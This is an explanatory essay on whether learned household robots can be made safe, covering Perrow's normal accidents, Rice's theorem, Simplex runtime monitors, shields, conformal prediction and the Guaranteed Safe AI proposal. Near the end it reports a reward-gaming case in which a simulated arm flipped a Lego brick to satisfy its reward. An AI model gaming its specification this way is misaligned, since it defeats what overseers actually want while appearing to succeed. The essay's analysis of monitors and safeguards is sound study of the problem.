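Saba (2022), reviewing the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* under the same title, recalls John McCarthy's remark that people can build systems they can't understand. A program in McCarthy's language LISP can rewrite itself while it runs. No general method predicts what such programs will do, but computers run them without difficulty. Saba also doesn't think the limits of today's mathematics justify the word "never".

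This answers the claim that engineers can build only what they can model. But a robot that nobody can model may work well and still fail in ways nobody can predict. *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that complexity may rule out formal guarantees of safety for intelligent systems without ruling out the systems themselves. Saba also finds the original argument compelling on one point, that self-driving cars change the traffic they learn from.

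### What the robots of 2026 change

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests because they can't cope with sequences of data that are absent from their training material. Results from robots already refute this claim if it is taken literally. Figure's robot completed more than half of its trials in unfamiliar homes, and π0.7 folded T-shirts with arms that were new to the task.

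Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a bedroom in one house is much like a bedroom in another, so these robots never left the training distribution. They may be right, but then homes are regular enough for a learned model to handle a good part of the work, which is enough to support the coping claim. The reply could also make their prediction untestable, if they count every success as proof that the situation was not new. To avoid this, they would have to name in advance some tasks they expect no robot to learn.

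The results don't refute the larger claim about AGI. No robot yet works in an arbitrary kitchen as well as a person does, and success at chores doesn't show that one ever will. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge a similar limit to their own evidence. They spend much of the 2026 paper on flawed benchmarks for language models, but concede that bad tests can't prove a claim about every possible machine.

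Past predictions about what machines could never do have a poor record. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cites prominent computer scientists who declared that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. This record is a reason to distrust such predictions, but it does not refute any particular argument.

### Perrow's normal accidents

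The sociologist Charles Perrow located the problem in the machinery that people build. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room's indicator suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed only the command and not the valve's position. Misreading the situation, the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Perrow's general argument runs as follows:

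1. In a system with many interacting parts, small failures can combine in ways that nobody has foreseen.
2. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one event quickly triggers the next, nobody has time to understand the combination and stop it.
3. Safeguards are parts too, so adding them creates new interactions.
4. Therefore such a system will sooner or later have an accident that nobody foresaw, whatever safeguards it has.

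The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. Fifty parts form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Adding one safeguard creates another 50 pairs and 1,225 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but somebody would have to check them to know that. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, pieces of metal sheeting that designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

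A safeguard can still remove much more risk than it adds. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous action in 100. Adding a second monitor that misses equally often, but independently, would reduce this to one in 10,000. If a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a dirty camera, about one dangerous action in 900 gets past them. That is many more than if the misses were independent, but still only about a ninth as many as get past a single monitor. The second monitor could also cause accidents, for example by stopping a car on a railway crossing, and these must not outweigh the accidents it prevents.

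The argument applies to robots to the extent that their work is tightly coupled. A robot clearing a table can usually put down the plate and wait for an hour, but a car on a freeway can't stop and wait, and the kitchen robot can't undo a wash. Software updates couple a whole fleet, because one change reaches thousands of machines within days. In Waymo's school bus fault, an old rule about making way interacted with a new method of prediction, which is the kind of interaction Perrow described.

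### The reply from high-reliability organizations

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began to study organizations that ran hazardous, tightly coupled operations with few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described the flight decks of US aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Jets land within about a minute of one another on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are young and soon leave. The crews train constantly and check one another's work. At busy times, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even junior sailors can stop a landing.

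On this view, good organization can keep accidents rare even in the systems that worried Perrow. But the researchers chose organizations with good records. To show that the practices cause the reliability, they would also need to know how many organizations followed them and still had accidents.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's was the better guide. He found a series of close calls, including several to which safety measures contributed. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal to launch, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them.

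The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Perrow did not mean that accidents were frequent when he called them "normal". He compared them to death, which is normal though each person dies only once. The Berkeley researchers were interested in how often accidents happen, and none of Sagan's close calls ended in a nuclear explosion. Perrow's argument therefore counts against the no-surprise claim but does not set a minimum failure rate.

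The carrier crews' methods also depend on people who notice something odd and have the authority to stop work. Robot companies employ such people as remote operators and technicians, and hope to need fewer of them. Cutting these jobs would remove one of the best-tested sources of reliability, unless the robots become equally good at noticing trouble.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

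No program can correctly tell, for every possible dishwasher control program, whether it would output "start" when its input is "hearing aid in the rack". Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, we could write a control program that first runs P and then, if P stops, outputs "start" whatever its input. This control program would output "start" with the hearing aid in the rack if and only if P stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

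The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Engineers have proved important properties of real compilers and operating systems. A checker may also return "don't know", in which case developers can reject the program and write a simpler one.

Rice's theorem does not rule out checking a typical neural network's output for every image its camera can deliver, because the network performs a fixed number of steps for each image and then stops, and the number of possible images is finite. The check is impractical, however, because even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^24,000 possible versions. Checking them all would also not settle which images show a mug with something in it.

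### No free lunch

David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996. It states that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on questions outside its training data, averaged over all possible ways the world could assign answers to questions, with each given the same weight. A year later, Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar no-free-lunch theorem for algorithms that search for the best of many options.

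Suppose dishes differ in three yes-or-no features, such as whether they are shiny. That makes eight kinds of dish. A robot has learned whether to wash each of six kinds and has to guess for the other two. There are four possible pairs of right answers. Whatever the robot guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one. Averaged over the four cases, it gets one of the two right, the same as it would by tossing a coin.

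This holds only because every pair of answers counts equally, including pairs that make no sense given the other six dishes. Real kitchens follow regular patterns. Wet things drip, heavy things fall, and most bowls on a table after dinner need washing. A learner whose assumptions match such patterns can do much better than chance. The theorem applies to people and crows too, and they can cope with new situations, so it doesn't show that robots can't.

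The theorem does show that every learner needs assumptions, and even a useful assumption can mislead, as with the freshly glued bowl. Landgrebe and Smith report that the AI researcher François Chollet infers from the theorem that a problem-solving algorithm can be understood only in relation to a specific problem. A claim that a robot is generally competent therefore needs a description of the places and tasks it covers.

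### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A regulator, such as a thermostat or a robot, acts to keep outcomes within bounds despite disturbances. Suppose that, for any given response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. With D possible disturbances and R possible responses, there are then at least D/R different outcomes, whichever responses the regulator uses. With twelve disturbances and three responses, for example, there are at least four outcomes. Reducing them to one would require at least twelve responses.

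An open-ended world has no fixed limit on disturbances, but the law of requisite variety may restrict a robot with a finite repertoire less than it seems to, because the robot can combine its operators into sequences. A planner that could use only one of its 20 operators against each of 1,000 kinds of disturbance would be left with at least 50 different outcomes. The same 20 operators yield 3.2 million sequences of five steps, although many of those would be impossible or pointless.

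More importantly, Ashby's condition often fails, because one response can deal with many disturbances. If the robot sets a doubtful dish aside and asks its owner, the result is much the same whether the dish contains a hearing aid, a wedding ring or wet glue. The owner may also be happy with many different outcomes, as long as nothing breaks. The law therefore sets a minimum number of responses only for disturbances that need different treatment. Even with enough responses, the robot still has to recognise when to use each one.

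### Possible failures and low failure rates

None of these arguments supports the conclusion that failure rates must stay high. Suppose a fleet is expected to have 1,000 failures in its first year, and the expected number halves each year after that. It never reaches zero, so another failure is always possible, but the expected total over all years is only 2,000.

A permanent minimum would require a continuing source of failures, which changes in the world could provide. Suppose these changes create ten new hazards a year, and each causes three failures before the robots' makers deal with it. A fleet that does a million jobs a year would then have 30 such failures, however well it handled the old hazards. The makers can't stop new hazards from arising, but they can reduce the number of failures each one causes by making the robots more cautious or fixing faults faster.

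Commercial aviation shows that a death rate can fall very low even while surprises continue. Perrow classed aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Barnett and Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, about a 39-fold improvement.

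That recent period includes the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down, partly to make it handle like earlier models. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, it repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crews lost control. The second crash came less than five months after the first, when Boeing already knew about the danger. These crashes show that aviation has not met the no-surprise claim, although its record on the rate claim is outstanding.

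Household robots can't simply copy aviation. Airliners fly between prepared runways, under air traffic control, and avoid the worst weather. Regulators can ground a whole type of plane, and investigators study each major accident for months. Aviation also took half a century and many deaths to become as safe as it is. A kitchen robot can at least learn from less serious failures, since most of its mistakes will do minor damage, such as breaking a mug, and won't kill anyone.

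Airliners and VLAs also differ in the evidence available for their safety. Under the certification rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate this by flying. Manufacturers therefore work from the design. They measure how often parts such as pumps and valves break, install several independent ones, and calculate how often all of them would break together. A VLA has no comparable parts, so its makers can't use the failure rates of individual weights to calculate how often the robot will mistake a glued bowl for a dirty one.

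### People in new situations

Rapaport and Simon both point out that people fail in new situations too. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The plane could still fly, but the confused crew stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Five months earlier, birds had disabled both engines of an airliner over New York, but its pilots landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived. Both crews faced a rare emergency with little time, and nobody could have been sure beforehand which crew would handle it safely.

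The comparison is a good answer to anyone who would reject a robot for any failure. A tired guest might well have put the mug in the dishwasher without looking inside. If a robot ruins fewer hearing aids than guests do, its owner has little reason to complain that it isn't perfect. The Hudson landing also complicates the aviation comparison, because airliners are safe partly because pilots can improvise when the automation fails, and a robot that works alone has no pilot.

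Comparing robots with fallible humans is less helpful when the question is predictability. Most people have a fair idea of what a tired guest might overlook, and they know that a guest who hears something rattle will probably check. They don't have a similar sense of how a robot that folds towels perfectly will behave in a situation its makers never considered. A guest's mistake also affects only one kitchen, whereas every robot with the same software may make the same one.

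## What can be guaranteed: monitors, operating limits and proofs

Nobody can list everything that might get in a robot's way, but engineers can prevent collisions without such a list. A robot that always keeps enough room to stop won't hit whatever is ahead, whether it's a toddler or a fallen tablecloth. To ensure this, engineers reason about the robot's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and they don't need to know what the obstacle is. Several kinds of guarantee work this way, and each holds only under conditions that somebody has to check.

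### A simple controller standing by

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), which applies it to AI agents that do engineering work, traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha and mentions uses in flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its parts. A high-performance controller, nowadays often a neural network, normally runs the machine but has no guarantee. A much simpler safe controller can get the machine out of danger, and a runtime monitor switches to it when the machine comes too close to an unsafe state. Engineers originally wanted the design as a safe way to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment.

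Suppose the kitchen robot is rolling at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*, and full braking slows it at a rate *b*. It then needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The safe set consists of all states in which it has at least that much room:

```
h  =  d − v²/(2b)        the robot is in the safe set if h ≥ 0
```

The fallback action is full braking. As the robot brakes, *d* and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so *h* stays constant. A robot that starts braking inside the safe set therefore stops before it hits the obstacle.

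Ten times a second, the monitor checks whether the robot could still stop in time if the network accelerated as hard as the motors allow until the next check. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, can brake at 2 m/s² and can accelerate at 1 m/s². In a tenth of a second it could travel 10.5 cm and reach 1.1 metres per second, then need another 30 cm to stop. The monitor therefore brakes if the obstacle is less than 41 cm away and otherwise leaves the network in control. Either way, the robot is still in the safe set at the next check and, by the same reasoning, at every check after that.

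This argument uses no facts about the network. It holds for a VLA with billions of weights, and it still holds after the next update. But it does use facts about the floor and the obstacle, and other assumptions give other braking thresholds:

| What the monitor assumes | Distance at which it brakes |
|---|---|
| Dry floor, obstacle stands still | 0.41 m |
| Wet floor (braking at 1 m/s²), obstacle stands still | 0.71 m |
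| Dry floor, obstacle approaches at 1 m/s | 1.06 m |
| Wet floor, obstacle approaches at 1 m/s | 1.91 m |

If the monitor assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet, the robot starts braking 41 cm from the obstacle and hits it at about 0.4 metres per second. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) considers a similar case, a car that drives from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch. According to the paper, engineers have to show that the monitor detects the hazard early enough and that the fallback can keep the car in the safe set. They also have to examine every sensor, power supply and processor that the controller and its safeguard share.

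A monitor that assumes the worst is safe in all four cases, but a robot that must keep 1.9 metres away from everything that could move won't get much done in a small kitchen. Slowing down to 0.3 metres per second would reduce that distance to about 0.6 metres, but the robot would take three times as long to get anywhere. DARPA's *ANSR*, which describes a research programme on trustworthy AI, also notes that frequent fallbacks keep a system safe but prevent it from accomplishing its mission.

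Some of this restriction is avoidable. Engineers often can't calculate the exact safe set, so they certify a smaller one, which restricts the learned controller more than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives the learned controller more freedom by calculating the safe region for the current conditions and switching between several fallback controllers. In the paper's tests, the system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and the method protected a controller trained by imitation.

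### Shields for robots that learn by trial

A robot that learns by trial and error needs protection most at the beginning, when many of its attempts are bad. Researchers call this protection a shield. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) explains that a shield monitors or corrects actions so that the system obeys constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example, a constraint might be that the robot never starts the dishwasher before checking every item inside.

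A shield must block any action that could leave the robot unable to avoid a forbidden state later. Suppose a robot uses one unit of charge for each room it crosses and must never run out of power away from its charger. If it is two rooms from the charger with three units left, it must not go a room further, because it would then have two units left and need three to get back. To identify such actions in advance, software lists the forbidden states, adds every state in which every available action could lead to a state already on the list, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a state on the list.

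Neither the braking monitor nor the battery shield would have saved the hearing aid, since the robot hit nothing and had plenty of charge. Safeguards for self-driving cars are similarly narrow. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), they mainly check that the car avoids collisions, stays within road boundaries and attempts only feasible manoeuvres. The paper's framework adds a check on whether the car can still complete its mission.

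A shield could enforce a rule against washing unidentified items but, like Waymo's checking layer, it would depend on a neural network's perception. A second copy of that network would tend to make the same mistakes. Nuclear engineers have this problem with their control software and, according to *GURU*, use differently designed systems to address it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also favours safeguards that use different algorithms or types of sensor.

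### How far to trust a network's label

A network can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, so its confidence is a poor basis for a safeguard. Conformal prediction instead uses errors measured on test examples.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled pictures of mugs that the network has not trained on. For each picture, software scores how badly the correct label fits the network's output, for example as one minus the probability the network assigned to that label. The software takes the 95th smallest score as a threshold. For a new mug, it keeps every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. The robot carries on if only "empty" remains, and looks inside or asks if both "empty" and "occupied" remain.

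In general, with *n* test examples and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is:

```
P(the remaining labels include the correct one)  ≥  1 − α
```

The proof assumes that the new mug is no different in kind from the other 99, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds for any network, but a bad one will often leave the robot with several labels.

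The assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. It holds for independent samples from an unchanging source, but generally fails when a robot moves to a new home, because the developer's 99 mugs came from other kitchens.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all mugs. If one mug in a thousand has something in it, the software could drop the label "occupied" for every occupied mug and still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The developer could set a separate threshold for occupied mugs, but would first have to think of treating them as a category, and would need at least 19 labelled examples of them for a 95 per cent guarantee.

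Small error rates also add up. Suppose the braking monitor relies on a conformal guarantee that, with 99 per cent probability, an obstacle is no more than 5 cm closer than the camera-based estimate. The monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so the guarantee allows an average of 360 larger errors an hour. Most would happen when nothing is nearby, but the proof that the robot never collides no longer holds.

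In *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Bhatt and Li use conformal prediction to attach a calibrated confidence to messages between simulated cars. One car tells another in plain language about traffic the second can't see, and the receiving car gives more weight to messages that reduce its own uncertainty. The confidence values reflect actual reliability, as Bhatt and Li write, on average and for messages like those in the calibration data. A message about an unfamiliar kind of intersection could be much less reliable than its confidence value suggests.

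### Operating limits and safe stopping

Operating limits keep a robot in conditions where the assumptions behind its guarantees are likely to hold. For the braking monitor, they might include a minimum grip on the floor and a maximum speed for anyone nearby. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such conditions into a contract for each component. The contract for a perception network would state, for example, the sensor quality and surroundings the network needs. When these conditions aren't met, the component should report "unknown" so that the rest of the system doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

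This works only if something can detect that the robot has reached a limit. A robot can measure the light in a room or the slope of a floor, but not whether a family keeps valuables in its mugs. Its makers could tell owners to empty all mugs first, but this would rely on owners remembering, and they will eventually forget.

When a robot reaches an operating limit, the usual fallback is to stop. This is fine for a robot holding a plate, but one that stops with a pan on a lit stove leaves the danger in place. A two-legged robot that cuts the power to its motors falls over. A drone can't hover indefinitely, so it has to find a place to land where it won't hurt anybody.

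*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) describes a system that assesses landing sites by applying explicit rules to a neural network's description of the ground. The system was more robust than small learned systems in 72 simulated scenarios and 100 trials with real hardware connected to a simulation. Its main weakness was that the network sometimes described the ground incorrectly, so the rules were applied to false information.

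Pulling over can also be the wrong fallback. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was, dragging her about 20 feet.

A fallback therefore has preconditions, like a planner's operator, and McCarthy's qualification problem applies to them too. Designers have to consider both when the robot should stop and what it may be carrying, heating, holding up or standing on at that moment.

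### Provable control and DARPA's programme

In a speech reported in IO+'s *Beyond the chatbot* (2026), Shankar Sastry, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that a chatbot's user can try again after an error, while a robot's error can destroy expensive equipment or kill someone. He argues for combining control theory, which provides firm safety boundaries backed by proofs, with reinforcement learning, which handles conditions that are hard to predict.

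The braking monitor is a small example of such a boundary. IO+ says the combination has produced robots that open doors and beat Google DeepMind's robots at table tennis. These skills are impressive, but they don't test the safety boundaries. The article also calls the result "inherently safe", which is an overstatement because a boundary protects people only from the dangers it describes.

DARPA has funded similar work through Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) describes a three-phase plan ending with a live surveillance exercise by an autonomous system. DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it withstands disturbances, including deliberate attacks, if people have evidence to assess its safety, and if it behaves predictably relative to a specification. According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025),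 the programme's annual budget rose from $9.6 million in fiscal 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million for 2026, probably in part because the work was nearly complete.

*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone search system. A simulated drone had five minutes to find particular cars in a neighbourhood 500 metres across, sometimes at night or in snow or fog, and had to stay out of forbidden zones. Neural networks identified the cars. An explicit world model combined sightings over time and discarded impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. A symbolic planner then divided the drone's time among the areas to search.

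The system found 61.8 per cent of its targets on average, compared with 29.6 per cent for a combination of existing perception and planning software. Without the world model it found 40.3 per cent, which is good evidence that explicit reasoning helped. But the drone started with a correct map of the walls, trees and roads, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have. The experiment measured how often the system succeeded and did not prove any limit on its failures.

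*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes the simulator, which ANSR's teams also used for an interim evaluation. Simulation provides only initial evidence. Vanderbilt University's description of an ANSR project, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, starts from the premise that nobody has yet demonstrated the benefits of neurosymbolic AI in "convincing, scaled examples".

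DARPA's later *CLARA* programme aims to integrate learning and reasoning more tightly. DARPA argues that adding reasoning components to a trained model gives developers only weak assurance. The braking monitor is also added to a trained model, but its guarantee is strong because anyone can check from outside whether a robot has room to stop. Most things people want from a kitchen robot are harder to check.

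### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. In the braking example, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is that *d* stays above zero, and the proof is the argument about *h*.

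About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Applied to AI, this is a good argument for using theory as well as testing, but a weaker one for formal proofs, since bridge engineers also depend on estimates and generous safety margins.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model, pointing out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For ε = 0.001, that is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. A robot that takes ten steps a second completes 1,000 in under two minutes. At this rate, a 99 per cent guarantee for one hour would require an error probability of no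 more than about one in 3.6 million per step.

They also reply that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This may be true of a superintelligence, but a clumsy robot can do damage without an accurate world model. They are more persuasive when they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

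### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can prove much about AI systems in the physical world. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, answers him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson objects that a proof applies to a simplified model, and that even a good model needs detailed data about the starting conditions. His example is the Perseverance rover's Mars landing. Engineers verified that the landing software had no internal design errors, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. He expects guarantees about physical behaviour to be rough and to cover only short periods.

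Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but says that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature or requiring complete data about the starting conditions. She cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in a simulation where three extra springs stood in for the soft rubber of the bat. This approximation was crude but good enough for the robot to beat human players. It had no certified limit on its error, so she would add a runtime monitor that switches to a backup controller when reality departs from the model.

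This cautious kind of model works well for floors, because engineers can assume the worst plausible grip. For mugs, it would have to assume that any of them may contain something water would ruin. A robot using it would look inside every mug, and so would not have ruined the hearing aid. But the model would also have to include freshly glued bowls and every other hazard nobody has mentioned. The proof no longer covers the real kitchen if the model omits even one hazard, but if it includes them all, the robot may be unable to prove that any action is safe, and will then do nothing.

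Dickson also criticises the proposal's supporters for promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal asks for a quantified limit on risk. Ammann adds that a guarantee can take several forms, from a proof that two subsystems never run at once to a bound on the probability of overheating. These replies describe the proposal fairly, but a bound on probability supports the rate claim but not the no-surprise claim.

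Ammann suggests that a system could run for a limited time and then shut down or enter a safe mode unless it passes another verification. She also describes black-box Simplex, in which engineers verify only that a backup controller could still recover after the next few steps, as the braking monitor does. This works well when an action would cause harm quickly and a safe state is always close. It works less well when the harm could come hours later, as with a mug that the robot loads at seven and washes at ten.

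Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, supports using AI to build verified software but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this is no substitute for other work on AI safety.

### What cheap proofs change

AI-written proofs that a computer can check became common in 2026. A small, trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. Engineers can choose designs they are able to verify, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

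AI can greatly reduce the work of finding functions like *h* for robots. Finding *h* took a few lines of algebra, but a humanoid with dozens of joints and a neural controller needs a far more complicated function. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains how AI can search for such a function, called a certificate, while a much simpler program checks it. If proofs took little work, it would also be practical to repeat the verification after every software update, which would be useful for robots that change from month to month.

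Ammann directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), her predecessor David Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that the programme would broaden its tools from the control of physical systems to software and hardware in general. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. A firewall handles data in known formats, so its designers can describe its surroundings much more completely than a kitchen robot's.

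Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants people to examine these carefully, and notes that anyone relying on a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the actual system they are using.

Guarantees about robots depend on an accurate model of the world, correct perception and a complete statement of what people want. The proof about *h* would still be valid if the floor were wet, the camera missed a glass door, or the owner cared about something other than collisions, but it would no longer protect the owner.

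Better data can improve the model and perception. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models that software can analyse formally and correct as the systems gain experience. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a system that predicts accurately can still make unsafe decisions because of errors in memory, planning or execution.

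A robot that skids can detect from its sensors that its model of the floor was wrong. But if its specification leaves out something people want, its sensor readings may indicate complete success, as in the hearing aid example.

### Stating what people want

A rule covers only the cases its wording includes, and the people who write it can check that wording only against cases they think of. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide. Instructions in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets are near the bottom. A specification that captures everything people might want in every context is at the top, but nobody knows how to write one.

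Logical rules that use learned concepts, such as "never damage anything the owner values", fall in between. That rule covers hearing aids, glued bowls and many things the people who wrote it never considered. But it makes perception much harder, because a network now has to judge what the owner values and what counts as damage. The words are also vague. If washing a hand-painted mug fades it slightly, people may disagree about whether the robot has damaged it.

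A bad specification alone can make even a simple task go wrong. In 2017, DeepMind researchers trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick to the height it would have on top of the blue one. The arm learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues describe the case in a 2020 collection of similar failures, which Dalrymple and colleagues cite.

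The robot acted only in the simulator, which gave it the exact positions of the bricks, so neither a wrong world model nor poor perception caused the failure. A proof would not have helped either, because a verifier could have confirmed that the underside of the upside-down brick would end up high enough. The researchers could see that the brick was upside down and correct the reward, but an owner can't see that a robot has shut a hearing aid in the dishwasher.

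How much a specification has to forbid depends on what the robot might do. A planner with no operator for shaking a bag needs no rule about shaking. But GEN-1 can improvise. Generalist mentions that it shakes a bag to settle an object inside, reorganises misplaced items and reaches for falling objects. Shaking could break eggs, and reaching for a falling knife could injure someone whose hand is nearby, so a specification would have to forbid these actions while still letting the robot shake a bag of socks or reach for a falling cup.

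Generalist calls such behaviour "at times a liability" because it thinks what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. It also says that success depends on the task, the workplace and the user. One list of prohibitions would therefore not suit every customer. The company hopes to get better at steering robots towards what their users want.

Improvisation thus helps a robot cope with new situations but makes surprises harder to rule out. For each new technique, people have to decide whether the robot may use it on eggs, a laptop or a cat. Software agents also surprised their makers in 2026, without the complications of handling physical objects, so better sensors and hands alone won't solve this problem.

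One partial solution is to let the robot improvise only when it can undo the result. It could freely regrasp things or gently rearrange them, but would need a person's approval before cutting, heating, washing or throwing away anything. This applies the idea of a recoverable state to people's belongings. The makers would still have to list the irreversible actions, but that is easier than listing everything that could go wrong with them. In the hearing aid example, the robot would have asked before starting the machine, but the outcome would still have depended on whether the owner looked in the mug before agreeing.
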